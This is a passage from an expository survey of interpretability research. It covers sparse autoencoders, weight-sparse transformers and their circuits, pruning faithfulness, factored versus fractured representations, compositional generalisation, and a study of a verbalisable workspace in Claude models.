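For example, in the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, each component could contain one feature's column of the weight matrix and zeros elsewhere. The five components would then add up to the whole matrix. The model would need only one component for an input with one active feature, even though the feature directions overlap.

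This makes the sparsity assumption about mechanisms, so activations can be dense and features can overlap as long as the network uses few mechanisms at a time. A mechanism that reads both coordinates of the weekday circle could be a single component, so the circle would not need to be split into seven pieces. Absorption should also be harder. If the component for "snake" contained a copy of the weights for "starts with S", the sum of the components would include those weights twice, and another component would have to cancel the copy. An SAE has no such restriction, because its dictionary elements don't have to add up to a fixed total.

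However, the first experiments used small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The method still assumes that few components matter on each input. If a model's answer depends on thousands of weak contributions, like the weak clues discussed earlier, a short list of components would leave out much of the calculation.

### The position in late 2026

SAEs remain a standard tool, but researchers now claim less for them. Barez and colleagues advise treating an SAE's latents as one approximate description among several, not as the model's true features. They recommend SAEs mainly for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. For detecting known concepts, they consider supervised methods such as linear probes more direct and often more reliable. They also ask researchers to report how many latents never fire and how stable the rest are across seeds, and to check by intervention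 whether the model uses a latent. How to evaluate SAEs is still unsettled. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for example, reports polysemantic and redundant latents that earlier evaluations had missed.

Other researchers have begun to change the model to suit the SAE. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model around a fixed SAE so that its activations are sparse combinations of the dictionary's directions. This largely preserves the model's performance. A 2026 version trains the model and SAE together and pushes the directions towards being perpendicular, which makes the description unique and the features easier to recover. But the harder the training pushes, the less the model can use superposition, so the constraint can again reduce its capability.

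## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

If a model has few enough connections, a person may be able to read its own units and weights without a separate dictionary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They compared these with dense transformers that predict text equally well. This comparison is the most direct measurement so far of how sparsity affects interpretability and of its drawbacks.

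With sparse activations alone, each active unit would still be connected to every unit that reads from it. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the big advantage of sparse weights is that the units are certain to interact sparsely. Sparse weights also avoid interference weights, the unwanted connections that arise when features overlap.

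### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code that larger language models wrote. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 channels. After each optimiser step, the training procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights and keeps only the two largest after each training step, setting the others to zero. If a step changes the weights from 0.50, 0.02, 0 and 0 to 0.49, 0.01, 0.03 and 0, the third weight replaces the second. A dropped weight is reset to zero after every step, so it can return only if a single step makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight.

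Training starts with every weight allowed to be nonzero and gradually lowers the number allowed, usually over the first half of the run. The limit also covers biases and token embeddings. The main exception is a dense table that predicts the next token from the current one alone. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse weights don't have to store these simple statistics.

The models also have mild activation sparsity. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, the models keep only the largest quarter of the activations. This improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but stronger activation sparsity made it worse again.

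### Circuit size on 20 Python tasks

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the correct continuation is "in" if the line starts a "for" loop and a colon if it starts a "while" loop. In another, it depends on whether a variable was earlier assigned a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. This part, called a circuit, consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

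The pruning procedure gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches without changing the model's weights. It minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, a method called mean ablation. The switches are the same for every prompt and token. Gao and colleagues usually required a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

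They averaged the number of edges over the tasks. By this measure, sparse models had the roughly 16-fold advantage at any given task loss. When they instead removed the circuit and left everything else intact, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary in this sense.

### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues then interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The simplest closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

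1. Two neurons in the first MLP (feed-forward) layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy. At the end of the string, it looks back to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the prediction.

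If the second neuron has the value +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is close to +1 or −1, and its sign determines the answer.

The head's query, which helps determine which tokens the head attends to from the current token, seems to be the same whatever the text. The researchers tested this by fixing the query at a constant across the whole pretraining distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query, so a constant is a good but imperfect approximation.

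The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some of its nodes respond to only one thing across the whole pretraining distribution, but others do not.

### Counting brackets

The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text so far and averages a signal that is high at each opening bracket. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head applies a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

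Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. In a ten-token text, the average is 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two, so the model gets both right. But the average depends on length as well as depth. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without any new opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly close it with only one bracket. A comment with two unmatched opening brackets could also raise the average for a flat list and make the model add an extra bracket.

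Gao and colleagues tested both predictions. The unpruned sparse model failed on long nested lists, and on flat lists with a misleading comment. Dense models of similar capability also failed on the long lists. These results are some of the best evidence in the paper because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs unlike those they had used to find it.

The full circuit is more complicated than this description. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 edges between them. They judged these parts redundant and rescaled some of the remaining nodes to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, although their checks suggested it was harmless here.

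The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, is only partly interpretable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to understand this circuit, or the one for brackets, without data from the task.

### Capability against interpretability

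Making the weights sparser in a model of fixed total size shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. Increasing the total number of weights improves the trade-off. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed reduces both the loss and the size of the circuits.

One reason is that a wider model has more places to put each non-zero weight. Gao and colleagues note that the information needed to specify which weights are non-zero grows with the logarithm of the total number of weights. With a million non-zero weights, specifying their positions takes about 8 bits per weight if there are 100 million places and about 11 if there are a billion. Each neuron in a wider model also has fewer connections on average, so it is easier to trace.

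This improvement has not extended to large models. The researchers found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

### Constraint, optimiser or hardware

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. They conclude that such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

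Much of this penalty comes from multiplying by zero. Graphics processors are fastest when they load solid blocks of numbers and multiply them in specialised circuits called tensor cores. Scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. If only arithmetic took time, skipping zeros on the slower circuits would be faster once fewer than 6% of the weights were non-zero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

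Better hardware could reduce the penalty but probably not remove it. A chip for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, and this takes up room that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

We can roughly estimate how much of the inefficiency comes from the constraint itself. Suppose a sparse model has 10 billion weights, of which 10 million are non-zero, and the computer processes all 10 billion. If the compute penalty is between 100 and 1,000 and both models train on the same amount of text, the equivalent dense model has between 10 million and 100 million weights. Each non-zero weight would then do at least as much as a weight in the dense model. On these assumptions, the non-zero weights are used efficiently, and the inefficiency comes from storing and multiplying the zeros.

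The training procedure has to compute an update for every weight, including those it then resets to zero, before it can decide which to keep. The optimiser also stores running averages of the gradients for every weight, and discarding most of these averages noticeably hurt training. Many neurons end up inactive. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method is inefficient at trying out different sets of connections, which would fit with how hard it is for a weight to become nonzero again.

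*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids sparse pretraining by approximating each weight matrix W of a trained dense model as a product AB of two sparse matrices, then fine-tuning the non-zero entries. Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way gave a loss of 3.44 and took 21 million tokens of text. A model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45.

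This comparison leaves out the text on which GPT-2 was trained. The models were also only about 68% sparse, so they kept roughly one weight in three, while Gao's sparsest models keep one in 1,000. Researchers can therefore use a dense model as a shortcut at moderate sparsity, but nobody has shown that this works at the sparsity levels that produced the 12-node circuit.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

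Activation sparsity works more easily with current hardware. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the number of MLP neurons and how many could be active at once. The main model has 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer, with at most eight active on any token. A dense model with an MLP one eighth as wide reached the same loss.

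A language model described what activates a neuron and then used the description to recognise new examples. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would give 50%. Since the sparse model and the last dense model have the same width, sparsity must explain most of the gain.

The loss over the 35 models roughly follows

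L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015,

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that highly sparse models may not have to sacrifice performance. But the formula comes from five-layer models on very simple text, and at the greatest width and sparsity almost a quarter of the neurons never fired.

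Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, worked with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that rewrite the activations before each MLP as a sparse combination of directions from a very large dictionary. Fetching rarely used directions from memory would be slow, so the processor calculates each one when it is needed. The sign of each coordinate depends on the parity of some of the bits in the direction's index number, which makes the directions nearly perpendicular.

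They estimate that the largest of these models costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an equally capable dense model. It was trained on 20 billion tokens, while a dense model needed 3 billion to reach about the same loss. The extra text accounts for a factor of nearly seven, so most of the added cost comes from slower learning and comparatively little from the hardware.

| Model | What is sparse | Cost of matching a dense model |
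|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Weights (down to 1 in 1,000) and, mildly, activations | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Mack and colleagues | Features at the input to each MLP | 8 to 14 times the training compute |
| Korznikov and colleagues | MLP neurons (8 of 8,192 active) | An MLP 8 times as wide |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because a wider MLP does not make the whole model eight times as expensive.

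Software for sparse computation is also improving. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, used a simple penalty to make feed-forward layers more than 99% sparse with a negligible effect on performance. They wrote programs for Nvidia's processors that use this scattered sparsity to train and run models faster and with less energy, with larger gains for larger models. They focused on efficiency, and their results don't establish whether such models are easier to understand.

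### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A small circuit is useful only if it reflects how the model actually works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks that involved choosing the right pronoun. On a third, recognising questions, the advantage was smaller and only some of the sparse models had it.

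Drori then gave the pruning procedure a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran", the model had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No sensible model of English does this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. So pruning can create a behaviour the full model doesn't have by switching off the right nodes.

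Circuits for real tasks could also misrepresent the original model. In one, an attention head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. In others, a node had a different meaning in the pruned model than in the original.

The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the names had different genders. A circuit can then predict the pronoun either from the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that almost always failed when the names had the same gender.

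LayerNorm is part of the problem. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, and LayerNorm amplifies those that remain, much as it did with SoLU, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori kept the original scale, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Drori points out that these results count against the pruning procedure more than against sparse training. They may also exaggerate the problem in Gao and colleagues' work. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. He later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it took around 100 nodes to choose a pronoun. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, checked three circuits by hand, and confirmed the bracket circuit's predictions on the whole model. But those three circuits cover only three of the 20 tasks, and the 16-fold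 figure is an average over all 20. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits would not pass stricter tests, such as replacing a supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its value on a random input.

A researcher who replied to Drori had seen similar problems in other work and suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once. A circuit that works only because the effects of certain removals cancel out would then fail.

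### What circuit size leaves out

Counting edges favours sparse models even if their computations are no simpler. If six neurons all read from the same six channels, a dense model has 36 edges between them and a sparse model might have six. Zhang (2026) found in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that this can matter a lot. He removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image models and extracted a circuit for each of 100 kinds of object.

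With 70% and 90% of the weights pruned, the models' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as those in the dense model. But removing the same share of weights at random would reduce the number of weights in any fixed set of nodes by about as much. The pruned models' circuits contained slightly more nodes than the dense model's, which contained 15% of all nodes on average. They also shared at least as many nodes with one another as the dense model's circuits did.

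Gao's models may well be different, since they are far sparser and were trained under the constraint from early on. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two of three tasks, so counting edges instead of nodes can't explain the whole advantage. But the 16-fold reduction in edges probably overstates how much less a person has to understand.

Interpretability can also be measured by how far nodes matter only for being on or off, since such nodes are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in their circuits with two values per node and measured how much worse the circuits performed. The results were noisy, but models with more non-zero weights generally lost less performance, even though their circuits are larger. The bracket circuit shows why small circuits can need more than two values per node. One channel represents nesting depth by the size of its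 activation, so anyone who recorded only whether it was active would miss the mistake on long lists.

The tasks are also very simple. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated tools to understand them. They also think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

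### Explaining one weight at a time

Another approach is to study what each weight does across all kinds of text, without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, which wrote short Python functions describing when the weight matters, for example "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

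Each function describes where a weight matters. To test it, they removed the weight and then restored it only where the function applies. If the description is good, this should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover at most 25%. The function must also apply to no more than half of the text, which rules out descriptions that are nearly always true.

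| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to non-zero weights in the MLP layers. Drori's two models give the best comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. On the strictest test, a weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to have a reliable description as a weight in the other model.

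The sparse model has only about 2% as many non-zero weights as the dense model, so the dense model would still contain more explainable weights in total, roughly eight times as many if the sampled rates hold throughout. But they are scattered among far more weights that nobody can explain. Sparsity therefore helps mainly by leaving far fewer weights unexplained.

One neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. According to the descriptions, it uses different weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A label such as "detects numbers" would leave out this distinction.

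Most weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. Some may have a clear role that the test can't capture, because its functions rarely used tokens more than two or three positions away and could not use meaning. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Even with a description of every weight, someone would still have to work out how the weights combine to close a string.

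### Bridges to dense models

Since they don't expect to train frontier models this way, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with bridges before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that converts them back.

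Besides predicting text, the training aims to make the translations accurate and to make a computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other produce the same output as the dense model. If this works, the two models do similar things at each layer, and a circuit in the sparse model may correspond to one in the dense model.

In the first test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to its value for a single mark and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they changed a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction again moved in the right direction, but by less.

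This shows that the dense model has and uses a direction for the type of quotation mark, but not that it uses the same 12-node mechanism. A linear probe might have found a similar direction with much less compute. Each bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it could leave out some of what the dense model represents. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception, which would need less compute than explaining a whole model.

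Dense models may also be easier to interpret than this approach assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that computations in ordinary language models are as sparse in terms of MLP neurons as in terms of sparse autoencoder latents, and trace circuits directly through the neurons. If this holds up, some of the structure that Gao and colleagues obtained by holding most weights at zero already exists in models trained without that constraint.

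## Whether ordinary transformers factorise without being constrained

If ordinary training already separates a network's representation into parts, adding a constraint could reduce capability with little benefit. Experiments on small networks give mixed evidence on whether ordinary training does this. A 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models found something that resembles Bengio's narrow conscious state, although nobody had built it in.

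### Five processes behind one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that five processes generated together. Three were hidden Markov models, which move at random among three hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The other two were generalised hidden Markov models, also with a three-dimensional state. The first three processes each had three possible symbols and the other two each had four, so there were 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination became one numbered token. The network received only the numbers, so nothing in a token showed that it had five parts.

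To predict well, a network has to keep track of everything the past tokens reveal about the future. Shai and colleagues call this the predictive vector. For a hidden Markov model, it lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. When a token x arrives, the vector η becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

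Suppose the probabilities for one process are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two numbers are enough to store them, because the third follows. Suppose those for a second process are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A joint representation gives each of the nine pairs of states its own probability, which takes eight numbers. But if the processes are independent given the tokens, every entry in that table is a product, such as 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the four numbers for the separate processes contain the same information. With more processes, the difference grows quickly:

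| Three-state processes | Joint storage, 3^N − 1 dimensions | Factored storage, 2N dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

Factored storage loses nothing as long as each matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is a product of one matrix per process. This condition allows any pattern of influence between the processes that has no cycles, including hierarchies.

### Eleven dimensions instead of 135

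Before training, the transformer's activations needed about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of their variance. After training on five independent processes, they needed 11, close to the 10 expected from a factored representation. A joint representation would have 242 dimensions in total, but 135 would account for 95% of its variance, so 135 is the fair figure to compare with 11.

The main network had a residual stream of width 120, which is too narrow to store the full joint state in 242 separate dimensions. The more important test is therefore a network of width 480, which had enough room to do so but also factored.

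To test whether each process had its own subspace, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and measured which directions in the activations changed. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions counted separately and 12 combined, so they overlapped only slightly. The separation was already present in the token embeddings, before any attention or feed-forward layer. The embeddings had about 12 significant dimensions, which is what five separate lists of symbols require (two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four).

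When the processes formed a chain, each depending on the outputs of those before it, the transformer again learned a separate representation for each. Ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs also learned representations closer to factored than to joint, though the pattern was less clear in wider networks.

### Factoring first, even when it loses information

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the processes dependent given the tokens, because the genuine tokens can't be distinguished from the random ones.

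For example, suppose a message reports the results of two fair coin flips, but half the time it is replaced by one of the four possible messages at random. If the message is "heads, heads", the probability that both coins are heads is 0.625, and each of the other three outcomes has probability 0.125. Each coin on its own is heads with probability 0.75. Storing only these two separate probabilities and multiplying them would give two tails a probability of 0.0625, half the correct value. The separate probabilities don't capture that the message is informative about either both coins or neither.

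The transformers' activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the share of random tokens. They stayed there when that share was small, but when it was larger they later expanded, and predictions improved. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, because a network with room to represent the joint state first used a less accurate factored representation.

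This order could also come from gradient descent's more general tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, since each process's own behaviour is simpler than how uncertainty about one process relates to uncertainty about another. An experiment in which the simplest approximation was not the factored one would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The data also made a clear result more likely, because there were only five processes, all of them were always active, and they combined in a perfectly regular way. The networks had four layers, and most were trained on sequences of eight tokens, though sequences of up to 101 gave similar results. Shai and colleagues think large models are under even more pressure to factor, because no model could store everything in its training data jointly. That is a good argument against full joint storage, but a large model could still mix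 some things that a person would separate.

### Fractured and entangled networks

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have fractured and entangled representations. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training towards a single fixed objective tends to produce both faults. A representation is fractured if a network encodes one regularity several times in disconnected pieces, such as one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the leaves in the background.

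Their main evidence is the pair of networks that draw the same skull. The researchers drew a picture of what each neuron computes. In the network that people bred on Picbreeder, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the symmetry does not appear until the output layer.

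Changing a single weight in the bred network could open or close the mouth, or make the skull wink, whereas every such change in the trained network distorted the picture in a way that had no obvious meaning. The researchers picked examples that showed each network at its best and also published the rest. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

Rotating a factored representation can make every unit look mixed, so the trained network might have been factored along directions other than its individual units. Kumar and colleagues looked at its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and still found disorder. They also changed all the weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on which directions are treated as units. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still broke up.

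The comparison is less informative about what causes the disorder. The trained network had the same architecture as a layered version of the bred one, but it started from random weights and had to match a finished picture. The bred network grew from simpler ones over many generations, and people chose which to keep. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary methods to produce the same faults when they aim at one fixed target, and think gradient descent might avoid them if used in a more open-ended way.

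They also cite GPT-3, whose ability to add up objects depended on what the objects were. Such failures are harder to find in newer models. But a model can answer well and still have a fractured representation, so confirming or refuting the hypothesis would require examining a large model's internals.

### Why the two results can both be true

Shai and colleagues measured where a network stores information, while Kumar and colleagues were mostly concerned with how many times a network computes the same thing. A language model could store all its counts in one subspace but use separate circuits to count bricks and apples, both writing to that subspace. Shai and colleagues would then find a factored representation where Kumar and colleagues would find a fractured one.

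The tasks also differ in how much a network gains from reuse. The skull is a single picture, every pixel of which is in the training data, so a network with enough weights can draw each half separately without error. In the token experiment, 432 tokens can form about 10²¹ sequences of length eight. That is too many for any network to memorise, so the network has to use something that carries over between sequences. If this explains the difference, training should produce shared structure when there are many combinations to learn and disorder when there are few.

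### Plain networks on unseen combinations

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested a similar idea by varying the number of combinations. They built tasks from M modules, each a matrix of weights. Each task is defined by a small network whose first layer is a weighted sum of up to K modules. They trained an ordinary multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers with no modules, to produce the small network's output from an input and a description of the task. They then tested it on combinations of modules it had not seen.

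Performance on unseen combinations improved with the number of training tasks and the size of the network, even though a larger network can memorise more. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Transformers needed less data than perceptrons.

A theorem in the paper helps to explain why memorising loses out. To approximate any such family of tasks with error ε, a perceptron needs a number of neurons on the order of

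1/√ε + M.

With 16 modules there are 560 ways to choose three, and with 32 there are 4,960. Doubling the number of modules therefore multiplies the number of combinations by almost nine, while the number of neurons needed for the general solution at most roughly doubles. The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

How the researchers described the task to the network mattered surprisingly little. The table gives R² values for tasks with 16 modules, of which up to three were active. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average.

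| How the network receives the task | Modules readable from the description | Modules readable from a hidden layer | Performance on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of module strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A sentence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The list, scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

"Readable" here means that a linear function can recover the modules. In the last row, it can't recover them from the examples at all but can recover them from the network's activations, so the network learned a linear code that its input did not provide. Conversely, some networks that received the plain list lost the linear code in their deeper layers and failed on new combinations. Liang and colleagues likewise found that separate inputs don't help if later layers mix them.

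Scale worked only when the training tasks included every module and did not split the modules into groups that never mixed. If modules 1 to 8 only ever occur with each other, and so do modules 9 to 16, several families of tasks fit the training data equally well but differ on combinations that mix the two groups. Performance also fell when a few modules were rare. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise a rare module's few appearances. This fits Kumar and colleagues' prediction that fracture does the most harm where training data are scarce.

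The evidence outside synthetic tasks is weaker. Redhardt and colleagues asked four image generators for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes. Each model tended to draw a type of scene correctly more often when the scene's parts were easier to read from the model's activations (R² between 0.49 and 0.76). This is a correlation, and difficult scenes could lower both measures. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that the diversity of the data, rather than its amount alone, produced generalisation. Seeing more combinations led vision models to represent an image as a sum of one part per concept. The pretrained models DINO and CLIP did better than chance but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

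Nobody knows the true modules of natural data, so nobody can check whether a training set covers their combinations. Constraining the architecture may therefore still help where data are scarce or uneven.

### How researchers found a verbalisable space in Claude

The most direct evidence about large models comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), Anthropic's study of its own Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for the part of the residual stream that holds what a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to say it.

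Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the last layer. For layer ℓ, it computes

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

the average effect of a change at position t on the final activations at t and every later position t′, over 1,000 varied texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The averaging is important because on a single text the result would mix a general readiness to say the word with whatever the model was using it for there.

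There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions can span almost the whole residual stream rather than a small subspace. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding only a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

### How small it is

In the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, around 25 directions were active at a typical position. Together they accounted for at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions would. In earlier layers the readings were mostly noise, and in the last few they just predicted the next token.

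Twenty-five directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any one time, counting all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words on a list were animals, nearly the whole list was present after Claude had read the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as one idea, the category, spread over many words.

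### Swapping a spider for an ant

In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was prominent in the J-space. When the researchers replaced the spider component with an ant component and left the rest of the activations alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. It took effect in earlier layers than a direct swap of the answers, so the ant direction was probably not just encoding the answer "6".

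The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so we would expect those directions to have some influence over the output. A better test starts from a representation of the intermediate concept found without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same concept, then split this average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside contained only about 10–15% of the variance.

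| What the researchers swapped | Questions on which the answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

So even the larger part had most of its effect by changing the J-space further on.

Other tasks bypassed the J-space. Given a Spanish passage, Claude could name its language, name a famous author who wrote in that language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The same swap strongly affected some tasks and had no effect on others, which is hard to explain if the lens merely finds powerful directions.

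The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position. Claude still did almost as well on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. In the most severe version of the experiment, its performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and its summaries and translations became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

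### How far this supports Bengio

The structure found in these transformers is close to the one in Bengio's consciousness prior, with a large state that does most of the processing and a small one that the model can report and reason with. This division also resembles the one between system 1 and system 2. Bengio expected to have to build in the small state, but in these transformers it emerged from ordinary training. Gurnee and colleagues found it even in a base model that had not been trained as an assistant.

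But the link to words partly results from the method. The lens finds only directions tied to single tokens, so it would miss a workspace whose contents have no one-word names. Claude also learned from text that people wrote, so its workspace may reflect how people think rather than how sparse the world's dependencies are.

The study doesn't test the other part of Bengio's proposal, the sparse factor graph. A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not which ones determine which. The spider question depends on very few variables, but the researchers chose it for that reason. Testing Bengio's claim would require measuring how many J-space concepts are needed to predict another across ordinary text. The J-space also isn't a strict bottleneck, because the rest of the residual stream continues alongside it and is enough for many tasks.

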